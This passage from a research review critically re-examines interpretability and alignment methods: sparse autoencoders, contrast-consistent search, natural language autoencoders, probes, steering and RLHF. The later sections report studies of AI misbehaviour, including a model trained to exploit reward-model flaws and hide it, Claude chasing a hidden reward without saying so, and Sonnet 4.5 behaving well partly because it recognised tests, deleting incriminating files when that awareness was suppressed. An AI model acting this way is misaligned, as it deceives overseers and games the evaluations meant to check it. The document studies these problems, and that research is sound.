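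The SAEs may have lagged behind the linear probe because of their training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted to look like user prompts, and not on the model's conversations. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

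The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, a test that did not depend on anyone's choice of features because the probe had access to everything the SAE had kept. This probe scored less than 0.002 below the original probe on new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE). The SAE had discarded information that mattered mostly when the prompts changed, as they would for a monitor in real use.

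Smith and colleagues could not say how much of the failure was due to the SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle with this task. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or blurred them together. Or it may have represented the misleading patterns as cleanly as the real ones, so that training a probe on its output would not favour the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. The experiment with rebuilt activations suggests that missing information explains at least part of the failure.

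The team wrote that these results were disheartening but would not have made it change direction on their own. It also considered AxBench, the work by Kantamneni's group, and a study by Farrell and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons. The small number of successes for SAEs seems to have influenced the team most. If SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines. The clearest wins were on narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns used in code.

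So the team moved most of its effort from basic SAE research to other projects, such as comparing two versions of a model and examining models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to researching them if someone made progress on their main problems. It recommended that anyone still working on SAEs find out why the method fails on real tasks and spend much less time improving reconstruction.

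### Comparing trained features with random ones

A method can do worse in these comparisons and still have found real structure in the model. In early 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, compared SAEs with partly random versions of themselves to check whether the standard tests can detect such structure.

The artificial data mixed 3,200 invented features into activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE was set to the correct total number of features and the correct number active. The low recovery rates of 7% to 9% came from three SAE designs on data where some features were far more common than others. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions looked respectable. The low figures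 therefore don't apply to SAEs in general. But with unequal frequencies, every design found mainly the most common features, and many of the things safety researchers want to find, such as deception, are presumably rare.

The team trained three restricted kinds of SAE on real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B. In one, the encoder kept its random starting weights throughout training, and in another the decoder did. The third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each one close to its random starting point. The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on whether a language model could describe the features accurately, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact without disturbing others.

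These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because soft-frozen SAEs can learn a great deal while staying "close to random". Researchers measure the agreement between two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The soft-frozen directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times the direction of an unrelated concept gives a direction of length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This new direction has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which the rule allows, and 0.6 with the concept. In Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

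The gap is often wide for the fully frozen versions, which are a harsher test. An SAE with a random decoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. The exception was detecting a concept with a single feature, where a random decoder could match a normal one at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match any given concept by chance.

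That test is also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, on the same SAE with different random seeds. He found that two single runs of the one-feature detection test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Korznikov's team averaged three seeds, which reduces the noise, but it would still be hard to tell a good SAE from a mediocre one with a test this imprecise.

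These results mainly weaken the earlier evidence in favour of SAEs. If a partly random SAE scores about as well for readable features as a fully trained one, then readable features are poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov's team said explicitly that its findings were a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and not a verdict on the method.

### Better labels and better steering

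The complaint about labels in AxBench was not properly tested until May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with ones based on human tagging. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own posts with topics like "baseball". They checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

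When the pair steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, the results for several forums were about as good as AxBench's score for LoRA. On this model, LoRA had scored around 0.6 and SAE features less than 0.2. As a control, the pair ran 100 random features with the old Neuronpedia labels through their own procedure and got roughly the same poor scores that AxBench had reported for SAE features, so the gain came from the features and labels they chose.

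They also say that they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and that AxBench did not. But Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for every concept, so tuning probably explains little of the difference.

The title of the paper continues "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", which is more than the experiments establish. Prompting still scored highest. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, whereas the new SAE scores came from concepts like "baseball" that are easier to work into an answer. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that LoRA would have too. The experiments kept only the 50 best matches, so the result applies to the features most likely to work. The method also now needs labelled examples, which could equally well train a difference-in-means direction.

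Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether SAE features correspond to real concepts inside the model. Their results are good evidence that some do, since features they had matched to a topic by correlation alone usually pushed the model towards that topic. For someone who just wants the model to talk about baseball, it doesn't matter why prompting works better. They concede this and describe steering as controlled damage to the model that makes it less useful in production.

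Other recent work steers models using SAE features without needing labels for what the features mean. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measures how often each feature is active in a collection of texts that show the wanted behaviour. An algorithm then builds a steering direction that should move the model's feature frequencies towards those in the collection, while limiting drift from ordinary text.

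The test was to make a model ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as its causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, the method beat an explicit instruction for five of the seven kinds and another SAE steering method for most of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction was fairly competitive with the method for two kinds and did worse on the others.

This is the best result so far for SAE steering against prompting, though it comes from a single narrow task. Morise reports the best score among all the steering strengths that kept the questions well formed, whereas the comparison with prompting used a single prompt, with no similar selection. The method also used at least 10,000 example texts for each kind of question. AxBench allowed only 144 examples per concept, and a fine-tuned model might also do very well with 10,000.

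### Finding what nobody was looking for

All of these tests start with a known target, so they don't measure open-ended discovery, which is why many researchers value SAEs. DeepMind's team had a small success with such discovery during the harmful-request project. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison, so the winning linear probes were trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. The team doubted that it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand.

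Kantamneni's group also found that an SAE feature for punctuation was surprisingly good at distinguishing human from AI-written texts in one dataset, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the official labels were often wrong where they differed from one feature's classification. When the group had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the official label 25% of the time.

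In both cases the group later reached the same conclusions without an SAE. For example, they ran an ordinary classifier over millions of tokens of general text and found that it too responded most to punctuation. They counted this as a draw. I think that understates the SAE's value somewhat, because they already knew what to look for when they tried the baseline.

A fairer test would give unfamiliar datasets to two groups, one with SAEs and one with ordinary probes, and count the flaws each group found in a day.

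SAEBench includes an automatic test of how well SAEs help remove misleading correlations, but it can't fill this gap. Chanin found that on the test's usual settings, scores fell during training for two of the four SAEs he followed, as if training made them worse, and he recommends that nobody use the test. Another promising use of SAEs is in audits, in which researchers search a model for hidden problems. Smith and colleagues listed audits among the "signs of life" for SAEs, but did not claim that SAEs had beaten simpler tools in them.

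### Whether opinion swung too far

By the end of March 2025 there were four negative results, on steering, probing, harmful requests and removing knowledge. They were less independent than they looked. Members of DeepMind's interpretability team co-wrote three of the four studies, their own and those by Kantamneni's and Farrell's groups, so only AxBench came from a separate group. AxBench, Kantamneni's study and DeepMind's all relied mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a weakness specific to those SAEs could have affected all three. The repeat on Llama makes this less likely.

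Some conclusions went further than the experiments. Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders, which none of the three comparisons on Gemma Scope had tested. Korznikov's team was more careful and wrote that its numbers might not carry over to those methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites AxBench for the claim that SAEs underperform on practical applications, but leaves out the warning about bad labels. This is only one example, and short citations always lose detail, but hopeful claims about a method can lose their qualifications in the same way.

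DeepMind announced its change of direction two months after AxBench appeared, but Jørgensen and Hansen's reply did not appear until sixteen months after it. They write that optimism about SAEs has faded, which matches Potts's impression of a swing in opinion. Neither they nor Potts measured how many people changed their minds, or when. Researchers haven't abandoned SAEs. Chanin still described them as a core interpretability tool in May 2026, and people continue to publish new designs and new ways to steer models with them.

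These tests don't show how good SAEs might become. Fine-tuning on chat data closed half the gap in DeepMind's experiment, so part of the deficit was fixable. The lack of clear progress across eight designs suggests that SAEs may be hard to improve, although Chanin's audit makes that comparison harder to interpret. Even the most reliable test he examined, which grew out of Kantamneni's 113 datasets, was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed. Kantamneni and colleagues, like Marks, also acknowledge that even a perfect SAE might barely beat ordinary probes on their task.

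The replies so far have not overturned the narrower conclusion that, when someone knows which concept they want and has examples of it, a linear probe usually detects it at least as well as an SAE, and a prompt is usually the better way to steer. It is still unclear whether SAE features steer better than other directions in the activations, because nobody has run difference in means and LoRA on the Stack Exchange concepts. Compute is hardly an obstacle, since Jørgensen and Hansen's whole experiment takes less than a day on a single chip for most of the forums.

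## What happened when other alignment methods and demonstrations were re-tested

Other methods help show whether sparse autoencoders were an unlucky exception. Contrast-consistent search (2022) and natural language autoencoders (2026) were also attempts to read a model's activations without labelled examples. Researchers later found that both could score well on their own training objectives without working as intended. Researchers claimed less for linear probes, steering vectors and training on human ratings, and these methods have held up better, though all three have limits.

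### Contrast-consistent search

A model that learns from human writing and human ratings can repeat common misconceptions, or make false claims that its raters can't recognise as false. A probe trained on labelled statements helps only where people already know which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

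Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and records the model's activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word itself matters less. It then trains a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that make this loss small:

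$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term favors confident answers, because otherwise a probe could minimize the loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns's team expected few features of a model other than truth to have this structure.

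On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. The team also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result was the closest to the method's purpose, but it came from a single model because the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the others.

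The paper caused a good deal of excitement among alignment researchers, but also some early doubts. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* pointed out that the baseline might be too weak, since just telling a model that it is an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly could raise its accuracy above 67%. The post also argued that a model may represent many sets of beliefs that look like truth, such as those of the people it has read about, and that CCS might find one of these. Burns thought this problem was solvable because there would be relatively few candidates.

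A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the number of candidates has no useful limit, because a detector for any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the objective as well as a detector for truth could. For example, a detector for the letter q can give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question contains a q, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then exactly zero.

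The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a detector. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training might happen to produce a probe that detects truth instead. Farquhar's team at Google therefore ran experiments on three models, including one that Burns's team had used. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

In the simplest experiment, the team added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had learned to detect which word was added, with 100% accuracy. In the second experiment, the team told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and inserted a random opinion of hers into each prompt. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow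 instructions, the team had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result. In a third experiment, the prompts described Alice's general attitude without giving her view of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes detected her attitude on the texts where it applied, and CCS still worked fairly well on the other texts.

CCS also performed much like principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most without using any logical constraints. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that principal component analysis was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Burns and colleagues had already reported that it often found the truth. Their paper therefore contained evidence against their explanation of why CCS worked, although they took it as a sign that truth is prominent inside models.

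The team chose bananas and sheds to make the method fail, and no real dataset has them at the end of its reviews. Their result shows that CCS finds whatever is most prominent, which is a problem only if something other than truth is prominent in the cases people care about. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues looked at more natural cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). One of their datasets contains public statements with separate labels for accuracy and political stance. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political stance, even when the prompt specified accuracy.

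A second test used training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe, since a monitor for malicious code would mostly be run on harmless code. CCS assumes a roughly even split between safe and unsafe examples. A third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The methods included prompting and probes trained on easier questions, so these failures are not limited to CCS.

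*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed repairing CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which should remove a distraction like the banana. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still introduces CCS as a way to extract a model's "latent factual beliefs", which is more than the re-tests support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Burns's team for the claim that probing without labels can find directions related to truth. That claim is easier to defend, because CCS does find such directions when nothing else in the activations is more prominent.

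### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a much more ambitious method for reading activations without labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary English. An auditor can run an NLA on a puzzling transcript and read the result, without having to interpret features, as with an SAE, or decide in advance what to look for, as with a probe.

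An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a closer match and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the text. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect match. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.5 and the NLA leaves 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

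The text can score highly without being true, or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say themselves. In early experiments, some of their NLAs produced garbled text while their scores went up. To prevent this, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each one. They trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses before the main training. The explanations therefore sound like an account of a model's thoughts partly because Claude wrote its guesses that way.

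### What the first NLA paper showed

The paper's most convincing case study is of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. The NLA had led them to a testable prediction about something outside the model. But case studies of successes don't show how many other leads failed to produce a finding.

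In another case study, a demonstration of misbehaviour, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. When the team edited the explanations to describe even numbers as penalised, rebuilt the activations and used the difference to steer the model, it gave odd numbers more often. This suggests that the explanations reflected something the model was using.

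According to the same paper's appendix, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Someone who saw only the example might conclude that Claude secretly chases rewards, but the evidence comes from one toy prompt under particular settings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with other tools. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to work out the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, agents that could not search the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one,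 even when they had other interpretability tools such as SAEs.

This is a proper downstream comparison, which SAEs lacked for a long time after their debut, but some of its details favoured the NLA. The team trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. NLAs trained on a later layer, as most of the paper's were, did not mention the motive, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The team also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. That seems reasonable and would have helped SAEs too, but it muddies comparisons with tools that don't read internals. When agents could search the early training data that contained the planted documents, they did well and the NLA added nothing.

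The announcement's title promises to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", and its text says that NLAs "revealed" what a model was thinking, where the paper mostly writes that they "suggest" it. The announcement is also unusually plain about the method's weaknesses, saying that explanations can be wrong, that the audit was a toy problem, and that Anthropic tries to confirm an NLA's explanation by other means before fully trusting it. An NLA also writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript.

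### Outside checks for invented explanations

Anthropic released its code and several trained NLAs, so other researchers could test them within months. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the guesses that Claude supplies at the start. It first added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it almost immediately, which is a good sign, because the sentence was useless for rebuilding activations.

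The researchers then asked Claude to make its guesses false. The NLA trained on these guesses scored 0.68 for reconstruction, against 0.70 for one trained on normal guesses, even though 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible. The normal NLA's statements weren't much more plausible, and the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

These numbers come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a fifth of the data Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Its claims about a text's theme were true 64% of the time, but its claims about specific details were true only 24% of the time. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than the small model's, so the small model's NLA was better at reconstructing activations but made far more false claims.

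One possible reason false text can rebuild an activation so well is that a few true words provide most of the information needed. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that last word scored 0.67. Another is that the false statements follow a pattern. If the verbaliser always wrote about Portugal when a text concerned Peru, the reconstructor could learn to make the substitution. The central criticism in Šekrst and Geld (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

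*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative and how accurate the explanations were from four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A language model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time, so the explanations contained a lot of information. But between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA offered three different names, all wrong.

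When Lek's team trained its own NLAs, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their models, so better reconstruction did not make explanations more truthful in either case. The difference between the two results may come from model size or from how each team judged claims.

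All of these figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody can check directly what it was thinking. A model may be thinking of something that isn't in the text. In another of Anthropic's case studies, the NLA mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the rhyme that ended with it. A judge checking the explanation against the preceding text would mark that word as unsupported, although it was probably the most useful one in the explanation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only support in the text. High rates of invention are still a reason to distrust the explanations, since an auditor has no easy way to tell a hidden plan from a made-up detail.

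Evidence also suggests that simpler methods can extract the same information better, at least when someone knows what to look for. Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to the NLA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's explanations could identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better.

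### The NLA researchers' own follow-ups

Some of the most damaging evidence came from people who had built the method. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shares three of its four authors with the NLA paper. The researchers collected cases in which a model did something unexpected, then edited the prompt to find out why. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

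The test measured whether an AI agent could predict which edits would matter. Some agents saw only the transcript, and others could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. This held for agents from three different companies, and after a night of automated attempts to improve how they used the tools. The NLAs' outputs often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

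This doesn't contradict the audit result. In the audit, researchers had hidden a motive that didn't appear in the conversation, so an NLA could add information. In this test, the transcript already contained many of the clues. The test also doesn't measure how well NLAs suggest explanations that nobody had thought of, which is Anthropic's main use for them. But the result is evidence against reading NLA output as an account of why a model acted as it did.

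*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) offers a partial defence. Mossing had also worked on the original paper. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. Qwen usually did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text, so the NLA brought out information that the model couldn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so someone who wanted to know these facts could just ask a stronger model.

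They also tracked NLAs through training. Every skill they tested improved during the first 100 steps. After that, some kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at identifying the period of a book and at revealing the technique behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A team that used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training would have ended up with a worse tool for those two tasks. SAE researchers had the same problem with their own internal metric, but it took years for someone to measure it, compared with months for NLAs.

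Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training stage in which another model checked the facts. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. They found no way to make NLAs better at detecting whether a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, which fits the negative result from Karvonen's team.

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before it published the method and before any of this outside testing, and later used them on Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. They are useful in audits as a source of leads to check by other means. But the evidence doesn't support treating an explanation as a finding, and there is even less support for treating the absence of suspicious explanations as reassurance.

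### Methods that held up

Linear probes have performed well in these comparisons, partly because people expect less of them. In Burns's experiments, a probe trained with labels beat CCS by more than 12 percentage points. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for truth generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. But as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, someone still has to define and label the property first.

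Probes can also fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which a change of writing style alone reduced the accuracy of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and other work in which rewarding a model for deception made probes worse at detecting it. The information may still be in the model when a probe fails. In one study the paper describes, researchers trained probes only on cases where a model answered truthfully, so the training examples could not show whether a probe was tracking the correct answer or the answer the model was going to give. When the model answered untruthfully, probes on its middle layers usually still matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. New probes trained on the untruthful cases with correct labels recovered the correct answer nearly as well as in the truthful cases.

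Steering vectors have a more mixed record. In AxBench, prompting did far better than adding any single direction to the activations. Anthropic's auditors still use steering, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, to change whether a model treats a situation as a test, which a prompt can't easily do. In the rabbit experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 at a single token to make its rhyme end with "mouse", and succeeded only about half the time. Some of the other answers were odd or partly incoherent. These results are enough to show that a direction influences the model, but steering this unreliable is a poor way to control a product.

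Training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the most widely used of these methods. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It clearly works for ordinary behaviour, since chat models mostly do what users ask.

RLHF is weak where raters can't tell good answers from bad ones. Canavan and colleagues cite a study in which it made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. CCS was supposed to solve this problem. RLHF therefore counts as validated for everyday requests but not for work that people can't check, and its popularity is no evidence that it works there.

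### The record, and why it can't give a failure rate

| Method | Early claim | Later evidence | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.2% accuracy without labels, against 67.2% for asking directly | Often found planted words or opinions (Farquhar and colleagues), and was unreliable on harder data (Canavan and colleagues) | Researchers still test and cite it, but it is not a dependable way to find what a model knows |
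| NLAs | 12–15% success in an audit, against under 3% without them | Most claims lacked support in the text (Lek and colleagues), and they did not help predict behaviour (Karvonen and colleagues) | Anthropic uses them in audits to suggest hypotheses |
| Linear probes | Can detect a labelled property | Often matched or beat newer methods, but can fail when style or training changes | In use, and a standard baseline |
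| Steering vectors | Adding a direction changes behaviour | Prompting worked far better in AxBench | Useful in experiments and audits |
| RLHF | Makes models behave as raters prefer | Works for everyday requests, but can reward convincing errors | Standard practice |

A failure rate calculated from this table would be misleading. Researchers re-test a method when it is famous, when they hoped to use it, or when something about it looks wrong, and a re-test that confirms the original result is less likely to attract attention. The table also omits methods that nobody adopted, including any that would have worked.

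The same bias affects the methods that did well. Linear probes appear in many comparisons because they are the usual baseline, and most of those comparisons use tasks with clear labels, where probes are strongest. RLHF has survived partly because companies can quickly see whether customers like a model, while methods meant to detect when a model is hiding something get no such feedback.

The tests are not independent of each other either. Kantamneni and Marks worked on both the NLA paper and the later test in which NLAs failed to help, and Kantamneni also led one of the main comparisons of SAEs with linear probes. It is reassuring that people publish evidence against their own methods. But much of the evidence on which methods work comes from a few researchers with access to the right models, so a method that doesn't interest them could go untested for a long time.

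## What alignment methods are measured by when benchmarks are missing

Researchers who have no agreed test of a method still need a way to tell whether a new version improves on the last. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they mostly used two numbers, reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active at once). An SAE that can use more features at a time reconstructs activations more accurately but is harder to interpret. Researchers therefore plotted one number against the other and counted a new design as progress if it had a lower error at the same sparsity.

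An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss a concept that matters for safety. Suppose ten concepts account for all the variance. Nine account for 11% each, and the tenth, which is active when the model is deceiving someone, accounts for 1%. An SAE that captures seven of the large concepts explains 77% of the variance, and one that captures all nine explains 99%. The second is much better at reconstruction, but both are useless for catching deception because they miss the tenth concept.

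In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent months lowering the error without knowing what a lower error was good for, as it acknowledged in its December 2025 strategy document. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Nanda (2025) called the metrics "pretty mediocre" and recalled that they appealed to the team simply because they gave it a number to improve. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

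The team learned more once it asked what it could do with an SAE. Its prediction that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar prompts was informative because it could be wrong, and it mostly was. By contrast, nobody had said in advance how much reconstruction error would count as failure. Internal metrics are easy to compute and still useful for noticing that an SAE is broken, but they become a problem when researchers use them to decide which work counts as progress.

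### Why good tests are hard to build

Developers can test a spam filter on emails that people have labelled. Nobody has a similar list of the concepts in a language model's activations or the goals it pursues, so researchers can't mark an interpretability method's answers as right or wrong. They can measure how accurately the method's features reconstruct the activations, but this doesn't show that the features are the right ones, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

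Many alignment methods are also meant for systems that don't exist yet, some of which would be dangerous to test. DeepMind's team suggests imitating future conditions by limiting what researchers can do now. To study a model whose outputs are too sophisticated for people to judge, researchers could agree to show a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not read them themselves. This doesn't always work. The team thinks it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but it knows too little about what such models will look like to study them productively.

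A third difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. It then gets the same score as a model that would have behaved well anyway. Researchers had discussed this possibility for years but, according to DeepMind's team, saw only minor examples before 2025.

### The 0% and the 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's team used Sonnet 4.5 as its main example, citing the rise in measured misalignment from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports the general point, but its results are more complicated.

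The 0% comes from 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a selfish reason to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. They closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so a perfect score was weak evidence even apart from the problem of test recognition. Over 80% of the model's answers also included a remark about being tested.

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. Suppressing any of them made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions was 0% or between 1% and 5% for most directions, and the highest was 8–9%. DeepMind's figure is therefore the largest of 14 results. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and picking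 the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

The effect was probably real, because suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. But it varied by test. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on a set about financial crimes. Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and that the model had also improved. DeepMind's summary, that the tests were measuring awareness and not alignment, is too strong.

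It is also unclear why suppression changed the model's behaviour. The directions might encode information about ethics as well as tests. Anthropic thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and DeepMind's team acknowledged the possibility in a footnote. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when models misbehave in these scenarios.

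Nanda credited the result to a single pair of prompts and said that more ambitious interpretability had contributed nothing useful. The experiment did not compare the two fairly, because the researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand and did not put the prompt-based directions on the same scale as the SAE features. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, one SAE feature and one prompt-based direction stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. SAEs had also helped the researchers find the problem, by showing that features for fake content were more active in the final model than in an early version. Nanda's account, written within about two months of the result in a document about how easily researchers fool themselves, left out most of the result's qualifications.

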